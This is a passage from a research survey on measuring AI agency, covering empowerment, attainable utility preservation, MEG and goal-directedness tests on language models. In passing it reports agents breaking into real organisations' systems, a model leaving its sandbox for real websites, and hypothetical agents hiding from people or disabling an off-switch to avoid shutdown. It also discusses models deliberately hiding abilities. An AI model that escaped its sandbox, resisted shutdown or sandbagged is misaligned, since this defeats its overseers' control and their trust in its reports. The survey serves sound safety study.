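| Observability | Keeps no logs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

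Agreement was lowest on what actions an agent could take, the attribute closest to its impact. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so the standard settings don't always show what an agent can do. The rating rule also gave an application the highest rating for actions unless its code explicitly switched off code execution, so some of the eight high ratings could reflect a default that the developer didn't change.

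Settings for human involvement can also be misleading. An agent set to consult its user after every step may continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. In two of the applications, one agent consulted a human, but the agents that carried out the work did not. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after several attempts to find information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions the approval covers.

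Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools can edit files, send emails or steer drones. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

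Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for only about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools. A download also doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. More importantly, Stein points out that an agent's tools don't determine its autonomy, because the same tool can run with or without a person's approval. The trend is good evidence that agents are increasingly able to change things, but it doesn't show that people are checking fewer of the changes.

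A list of tools or permissions can also understate what an agent can reach. A tool that only transfers one cryptocurrency has a clear limit, but a web browser has none because an agent can use it to shop, post messages or operate other software. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave agents tasks on copies of real websites. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the copies for outside sites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed tests in which agents had broken into the systems of real organisations.

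### Empowerment

A more general approach is to measure how much difference an agent's choices could make to what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced such a measure, called *empowerment*, in 2005. Their 2008 paper *Keep Your Options Open* presents it as a way to quantify the options that an organism has and can perceive.

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the messages sent and the later state as the message received. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register at a later time. For a single action A and a later state S′, this is

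E = max I(A; S′),

where the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. I(A; S′) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that someone would learn about the action by observing the state. If every action leads to the same state, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes, the capacity is zero.

Suppose an agent has four possible actions and each leads reliably to a different result. Anyone who sees the result can identify the action, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose a reviewer blocks half of the actions at random, and the result shows when this has happened. Half the time the result still carries 2 bits, and half the time it reveals nothing about what the agent tried to do. The capacity is

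½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 bit.

If one of the four actions is to do nothing, and a blocked action looks the same as doing nothing, the capacity falls to log₂(7/4), or about 0.81 bits. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it leaves the capacity at the full 2 bits. Comparing the capacity with and without the reviewer therefore comes close to measuring directness, and an approval step that never blocks anything does not count as reducing it.

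Oddly, an agent has more empowerment when a reviewer always blocks the same two of its four actions than when a reviewer blocks at random, although both reviewers would block half of an even mix of actions. Fixed blocking leaves three distinguishable results (the two permitted ones and "blocked"), which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The measure also does not account for the stakes. An agent that can choose any of four names for a file has 2 bits of empowerment, while one that can either keep or delete a hospital's records has only 1.

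Empowerment also describes what an agent could do, which may differ from what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum need not be the ones the agent uses. An agent that can delete a database but never does has the same empowerment as one that deletes it every day. The original definition also counts only what the agent's own sensors can register. If an agent sends an email and never learns what happened as a result, this definition leaves out the email's effects, even if they are large.

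In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object that empowerment is too sensitive to how one encodes actions. For example, an agent that submits a whole computer command as one action has many more one-step options than an agent that types one character at a time, although both can eventually run the same commands. Looking several steps ahead reduces this difference, but the evaluator then has to choose how many.

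Applying empowerment to language-model agents requires estimating it from text, since nobody can list every state of a website. Song and colleagues do this with a measure they call effective empowerment. They estimate how much information an agent's actual actions carry about later states, rather than taking the maximum over all possible ways of acting. In a simple grid puzzle, removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, even though the agent had the same moves available and nobody intervened in either case. Effective empowerment therefore depends on an agent's competence as well as on how directly it can act.

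In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could administer an online shop. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. On average, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to their approximation. The measure could thus help identify when an agent gains access to more of a system, even if nobody flagged that moment in advance.

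The measure also counted some things that were not useful control. On a set of customer-service tasks that all the models mostly failed, smaller models scored higher than the larger model because they invented varied invalid tool calls and received varied error messages. Qwen's visits to the real Reddit and other outside sites also raised its score. Song and colleagues consider that score inflated because they want to predict success at tasks, and the model failed. But the agent's ability to reach those sites would be a real finding for someone measuring directness.

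Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. An evaluator could try to include this influence by counting people's later behaviour as part of the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does something comparable when it treats a robot's behaviour as part of the environment of a human who works beside it, and measures the human's empowerment. But if people were treated as part of an AI system's environment, the persuasive chatbot could score as high as a system that moved the money itself. The score would measure total influence without showing how much of it was direct.

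### Attainable utility preservation

Empowerment can't distinguish a trivial change from a serious one. *Attainable utility preservation*, a method by Turner and colleagues, comes closer by measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals. They designed it as a training penalty because they were concerned that a robot with a badly chosen reward could do something irreversible, such as breaking expensive equipment, before its designers corrected the reward.

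The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals in addition to the main one. For each auxiliary goal i, the value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent could earn on that goal if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. The penalty compares this with the value of doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing for now. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will get stuck, reduces the values to 4 and 9. These changes add up to 6 + 1 = 7. Turner and colleagues divide this by the goals' combined value if the robot does nothing, which is 20, to get 0.35. They then multiply by λ, a number that sets how cautious the agent should be, to get the penalty. With their default λ of 0.67, pushing the crate reduces the robot's reward by about 0.23.

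The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects people to switch it off can increase its ability to reach almost any goal by hiding from them, and a formula that counted only losses would not penalise hiding.

The measured impact also depends on what the agent's effects are compared with. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalize the agent for changes that happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted would let a robot that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal reduce its penalty by throwing the vase away afterwards. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

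The penalty reflects lost options, so it is closer to a measure of size and reversibility than of directness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the method as encouraging "conservative, reversible behavior". The formula is the same whether the robot pushes the crate itself or persuades a worker to push it. As with empowerment, an evaluator could calculate the penalty with and without a reviewer to see how much the reviewer prevents.

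Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. As few as five goals were enough to discourage side effects that nobody had specified, which suggests that the ability to reach one goal often goes together with the ability to reach others. Calculating how well an agent could pursue many different goals would be much harder in real environments, which are far larger.

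The simplest version of the method failed one test, in which the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. The agent could do nothing at the first step and still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately appeared to change very little. With the researchers' default settings, and staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling it immediately would be 1. It would have been 250 if the method had compared disabling the switch with being switched off. Turner and colleagues propose comparing what happens over several steps instead, which requires a model of how the world will respond.

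## Measuring goal-directedness by how well an objective predicts behaviour

Goal-directedness, the third of Chan and colleagues' properties, is the degree to which a system acts as if built to achieve a quantifiable objective. Because such an objective assigns a number to each outcome, an observer can work out what a system pursuing it should do, even when outcomes are uncertain, and compare this prediction with the system's actual behaviour.

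The words "acts as if" matter because the objective used in training may not be the one that best predicts behaviour. Suppose researchers train an artificial mouse by rewarding it for reaching cheese that is always in the right-hand corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to go to that corner whatever is there. While the cheese stays in the corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the right-hand corner" predict the same moves, so nobody can tell them apart by watching the mouse. If someone moves the cheese and the mouse still goes to the corner, the second objective predicts its behaviour better, even though it was trained on the first.

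One formal approach to goal-directedness is to test whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Another is to test whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and a third is to measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea of predicting a system's behaviour from its goals into a calculation. It describes an agent by the function it optimises and a device by a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. The same system can fit both descriptions. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is much easier to describe by the goal of winning,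 because describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Orseau and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equally likely at the start and then apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, and it takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Under the device hypothesis, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. The researchers averaged over the possible goals and values of ε for the agent, and over the possible rules for the device.

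The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

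For the straight route, the difference is 6.85 before rounding, so the agent hypothesis made the moves about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent were almost 100,000 to 1. A longer route can provide more evidence, so the odds measure how confident an observer should be, not how well the system pursues its goal. The random mover had a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither description predicted its moves well.

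The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent hypothesis scored 92.1 and the device hypothesis 64.5, which favours a device. When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3 for the same moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their result a subjective probability.

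In principle, the device hypothesis could include every possible computer program. But some programs plan towards goals, so a device could then imitate any agent with only a limited increase in description length. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which penalises this imitation.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the agent-or-device comparison. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing its goal can't be much shorter than describing what it does. The comparison also considers only what the system actually does, so it can attribute a goal to a system that fits the goal by chance. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were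 wider.

They therefore propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the intended side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

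0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it goes left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. Going right then gives a chance of only 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese should go left. If the mouse switches once it has had time to learn about the ice, this is evidence that the cheese was the reason for its moves. A mouse that keeps going right may simply have a habit.

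A further experiment tests whether being on the right is a goal for the mouse or only a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, but one that wants to be on the right for its own sake will still respond.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can correctly identify decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to change every relationship in the model in a way that the agents can notice. The procedure can also fail when agents share a goal. In one model, it treats a robot and the human it is helping as a single agent.

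Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives surprising answers for some machines. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A policy produced by reinforcement learning usually stays fixed after training and does not count as an agent, although the training process does. Language models are different because they can respond to new information in a prompt. In an essay on agency and causality, MacDermott and colleagues place them on the highest of four levels of adaptation, which they take from Dennett: evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They also suggest grading adaptation by its speed, its effectiveness and the range of changes a system can handle, whereas Kenton and colleagues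 only classify a system as an agent or not.

The criterion can also reveal influence that a system's objective seems to rule out. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from past clicks, which reflect how people responded to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would change, and so would the policy the recommender learned from it. The recommender would therefore count as influencing users in a goal-directed way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency in AI systems on the same criterion.

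### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose measuring how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on which variables a researcher labels as "mechanisms", the rules that determine how other variables behave. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse counts as an agent with these labels but not without them, even though its behaviour is the same. Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), doesn't need the labels.

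To predict behaviour from a goal, an observer must assume something about how well the system pursues it. If the observer assumed perfection, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that the system has the goal. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every possible level of success at the goal, and for each level they use the most random policy that achieves it, as measured by entropy. Maximising entropy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success.

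In a *Markov decision process*, the system sees the current state at each step, and what happens next depends only on that state and the system's action. In this setting the most random policies have a known form, which MacDermott and colleagues call *soft-optimal*. For a single decision, a soft-optimal policy chooses option d in situation s with probability

πᵦ(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s)),

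where U(d, s) is the option's expected utility and the sum is over all the options d′. The *rationality parameter* β determines how strongly the policy favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random. As β increases it approaches the best choice, and when β is negative it favours worse options.

The MEG of a system with policy π is then

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (ln πᵦ(dₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ))].

The sum is over the system's decisions, and nₜ is the number of options at decision t. E is the average over what happens under the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over β. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts a decision, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it.

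Suppose a mouse can tell whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A soft-optimal mouse would go towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). This matches the real mouse when exp(2β) = 4, so the best value of β is ln 2. The expected log-probability of the mouse's choice is then

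0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

The expected log-probability under chance is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so MEG for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, a very large β would predict its choice with near certainty, so the expected log-probability would approach 0 and MEG would approach its maximum of 0.69. The 80% mouse scores just over a quarter of that maximum.

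### Calculating MEG

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues find the best β with an algorithm:

1. Choose a starting value of β and a learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to calculate a value Q for each option. At the last step, Q is the option's expected utility. At earlier steps it also includes a "soft" version of the best value available at the next step: Qₜ(d, s) = E[Uₜ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × Qₜ₊₁(d′, s′))].
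3. Put these values in place of U(d, s) in the formula for the soft-optimal policy.
4. Subtract the expected utility of the soft-optimal policy from the expected utility of the system's actual policy.
5. Multiply the difference by the learning rate and add the result to β.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until β settles, then calculate MEG.

The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the algorithm starts at β = 0, the soft-optimal mouse moves at random and has an expected utility of 0. The difference is 0.6, so with a learning rate of 1, β becomes 0.6. The soft-optimal mouse now has an expected utility of 0.54, and β rises to about 0.66. β continues towards 0.69, where the two mice have the same expected utility. The quality of the prediction has a single peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower local maximum.

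An observer may also suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. Then MEG is the highest score of any utility function in a chosen class, such as those a given neural network can represent. The algorithm adjusts the network along with β, but it may miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on MEG. The observer has to choose which variables the utility functions can depend on. For an agent that takes instructions, these should include the instruction. Otherwise, an agent that obeys a different order each day could appear to have no goal.

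This search resembles *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, but MEG measures how far the system can be described as pursuing a goal at all. MEG adapts a maximum-entropy version of the method, which looks for a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Researchers often put other utility functions directly into that version's prediction formula, but the result then depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utilities from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 raises the expected log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, which makes the same mouse look more goal-directed. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same doubling makes the prediction worse than chance. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the score stays the same.

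### What the theorems establish

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG never changes when one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by a nonzero number.

They also prove that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln nₜ over the system's decisions, where nₜ is the number of options at decision t. A completely random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. For a task with 10 decisions and 4 options each, the maximum is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9, so a score of 0.69 would be close to a random policy's score, although it is the maximum in the mouse example. Anyone comparing scores across tasks has to account for the size of the tasks.

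Another theorem is that MEG is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the outcomes in the utility function. For example, a mouse in a maze without cheese has zero MEG towards cheese no matter how it moves.

They also prove a less obvious result about intermediate goals. If an observer who knows some intermediate state could not predict the final outcome any better by also knowing the system's decisions, then the system's MEG towards that state is at least as high as its MEG towards the outcome. The proof gives each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes that follow it, so a policy has the same expected utility whether the states or the outcomes are scored. An observer who suspects that a system is pursuing an outcome a week away can therefore look for evidence that it is steering towards an intermediate state tomorrow.

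This works only if the intermediate state contains enough information. The mouse's position alone isn't enough, because where the mouse wants to be depends on where the cheese is. The theorem also implies that a high score can't show whether an objective is a final goal or a means to one. Kenton and colleagues designed an experiment to make that distinction, in which the mouse gets the cheese regardless of where it goes.

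### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square up with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

The first experiment varied how often the agent departed from the optimal policy, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.9. Over that range, MEG towards the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and MEG with an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Any sensible measure should fall as behaviour becomes more random, but the gap between the two scores at ε = 0.1 is surprising. The agent usually took the best action for the environment's reward, yet a different utility function predicted its behaviour far better. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent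 rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this agent made mistakes at random, even beside the cliff.

In the second experiment, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG towards the environment's reward | MEG with an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
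| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goals are easier to reach, so more policies reach them and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, although the score rose slightly between three and four squares. Every policy in the table was optimal for its reward, so the agent was not optimising less when the goal was larger.

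The scores in the last column stayed high because the optimal policy went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent with the harder goal of reaching only those squares. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, probably because the search did not find the best utility function.

### Problems with MEG and later work

A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 has the same MEG as one that approaches it with probability 0.8, and only the sign of β differs. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad performance is as unlikely to be accidental as consistently good performance. But anyone who wants to know whether a system is serving or sabotaging a goal needs to distinguish the two. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random. *Evaluating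 the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a score that is negative in this case, although the score measures performance relative to ability, not how well an objective predicts behaviour.

Another problem is that any deterministic policy is fully goal-directed towards its own actions, because an observer can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does. Calculating a language model's MEG towards the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

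Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, favour simple goals in a different way. They ask how likely a policy is to be near-optimal for a random *sparse* reward function, which rewards only a few states or transitions. They compare this with the policy's likelihood under a less demanding alternative, such as an ordinary random reward function. A utility function invented to reward every action would not be sparse, so it should count for less. In practice, they train a classifier on examples of both kinds. In one test, they generated 10,000 environments with 10 states each and had a classifier distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was that optimal policies stayed in the same state less often.

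Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model, with preliminary success. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals can be found inside a model in this way. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and had classifiers guess the task from each network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because that method used a model's activity rather than its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their choice of classifiers may explain the failure.

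MEG also depends on which variables the observer measures. If a system is steering towards something the observer didn't measure, its score can be misleadingly low. The level of detail matters too, such as whether the observer records how much cheese the mouse got or only that it got some. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food, but there is always a finer distinction to test.

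They also imagine a maze where a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random movement then looks the same as pursuit, which they regard as a problem for definitions of this kind. But no choice affects the result in this maze, so every policy has a MEG of zero. Zero is the right answer if MEG measures evidence, but it does not show that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn against inferring a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of evidence for it.

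The score applies only to the conditions in which the observer measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first action can have very different scores if that action leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring a system after changes like those of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish its true goals from those that only fit its usual behaviour, but they leave this to future work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares agents' moves with optimal ones on grids of different sizes and with different numbers of obstacles, but the goal is already known.

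Another limitation is the computation MEG requires. To calculate it, the observer needs recordings of the system and also has to run other policies in the same environment to find out how well they would do. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares. They expect that the calculation may be intractable in much larger environments, where the observer would have to approximate it. Xu and Rivera designed their method to be easier to compute, but a classifier can only measure how closely a policy resembles the examples it was trained on.

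Other agents make the calculation even harder. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese while watching each other. The best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve the problem with standard methods from game theory grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents instead.

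Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes the fit between a system and the model an observer uses. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they began from Dennett's view that ascribing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Two observers who agree on the utility function, the variables and the environment will calculate the same MEG for a given policy. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

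## Separating goal-directedness from ability in language models

A language model that builds the wrong tower from a set of blocks may lack the ability to build the right one, or it may have the ability and not use it. MEG, which measures how well an objective predicts behaviour, gives both models a low score if their moves look equally random. An evaluator who took such scores as a measure of how hard models try would partly be ranking them by skill. ("Trying" here only means using an ability that the model has shown elsewhere. It doesn't imply that the model feels motivated.)

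### Comparing performance with ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The researchers compare a model's average result on a task with what it would achieve by acting at random and with what it would achieve by fully using its abilities:

GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(πc)] − E[R(π₀)]).

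R is the total reward a policy earns on the task, π is the model's actual policy, and π₀ chooses actions at random. The maximum is over all policies πc with the model's level of relevant ability, c.

Suppose a model's ability predicts a success rate of 80%, random actions succeed 20% of the time, and the model succeeds 65% of the time. Its score is

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.75,

so it uses three quarters of what it could. A weaker model whose ability predicts 50%, and which succeeds 50% of the time, would score 1 despite failing more often. A score above 1 means that the evaluator has underestimated the model's ability.

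The researchers applied this formula in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks that a model measures and moves by writing short commands. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure a block any number of times, so it can halve the typical error by averaging four measurements.

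| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
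| Combined | Measure the blocks, then choose and build an arrangement | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its replies.

For Information Gathering, the calculation has five steps:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, many times over, and record its errors.
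2. Take the true block heights from a run of the full task and add a randomly chosen error to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest and record their true combined height. This is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in step 1.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record their combined height.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times, then put the averages into the formula together with the heights of the towers the model actually built.

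The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, so the results come from an older kind of model than the agents now in use.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was small enough that it may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but did not. It then built towers that were less equal than they could have been.

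Goal-directedness scores depended on more than performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they did about as well as their abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the only task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, which lowered their scores.

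The researchers also tried to change how much effort Gemini 2.0 Flash made by telling it either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". On Information Gathering, encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. The researchers report that even the encouraged model remained far below the level that its ability predicted. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model came close to full goal-directedness on the same task.

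### Assumptions behind the score

If a model also holds back on the separate tests, the evaluator will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the earlier example, if the model could succeed 90% of the time but the separate tests predicted 80%, its true score would be 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64, instead of 0.75. The method therefore assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. This is plausible for measuring a single block, but a model that deliberately hid an ability on both small and large tasks would look fully goal-directed.

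Models might also do worse on a larger task because they handle long texts badly. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the separate tests one after another in a single conversation that was at least as long as the one for the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the main explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception on some versions of the task.

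A model also has to understand how the parts fit together. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always did, although on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The models ranked similarly on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a test in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait. But all of the tests involve blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before relying on the score.

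Finally, the score concerns only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, in which case taking one measurement per block would serve those goals well. A low score can therefore mean either that a model pursues a different goal or that it pursues no goal very consistently.

### Equivalent mazes and a useless key

Another way to control for ability is to change details of a task that shouldn't matter while keeping its difficulty the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with wall densities from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers made ten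 grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. These differences could be due entirely to ability, since larger and denser grids are harder. The researchers therefore reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure. A model that merely tended to move down and to the right would have done much worse on some of the altered grids.

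The model was less reliable when the grid contained an object that looked like a goal. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key, though fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal. A lack of ability is an unlikely explanation because the model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

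In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model that ignored it might be expected to take that path about half the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

A model can also start out pursuing its goal and later stop, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio or, in other runs, to maximise profits. They then gave it news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal but no orders to adopt it.

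The main drift score is the share of available money that the agent invests in the right stocks in a run without this pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. The run without pressure serves much the same purpose as the separate tests in Blocksworld, because it shows what the agent can do when nothing pulls it away from its goal.

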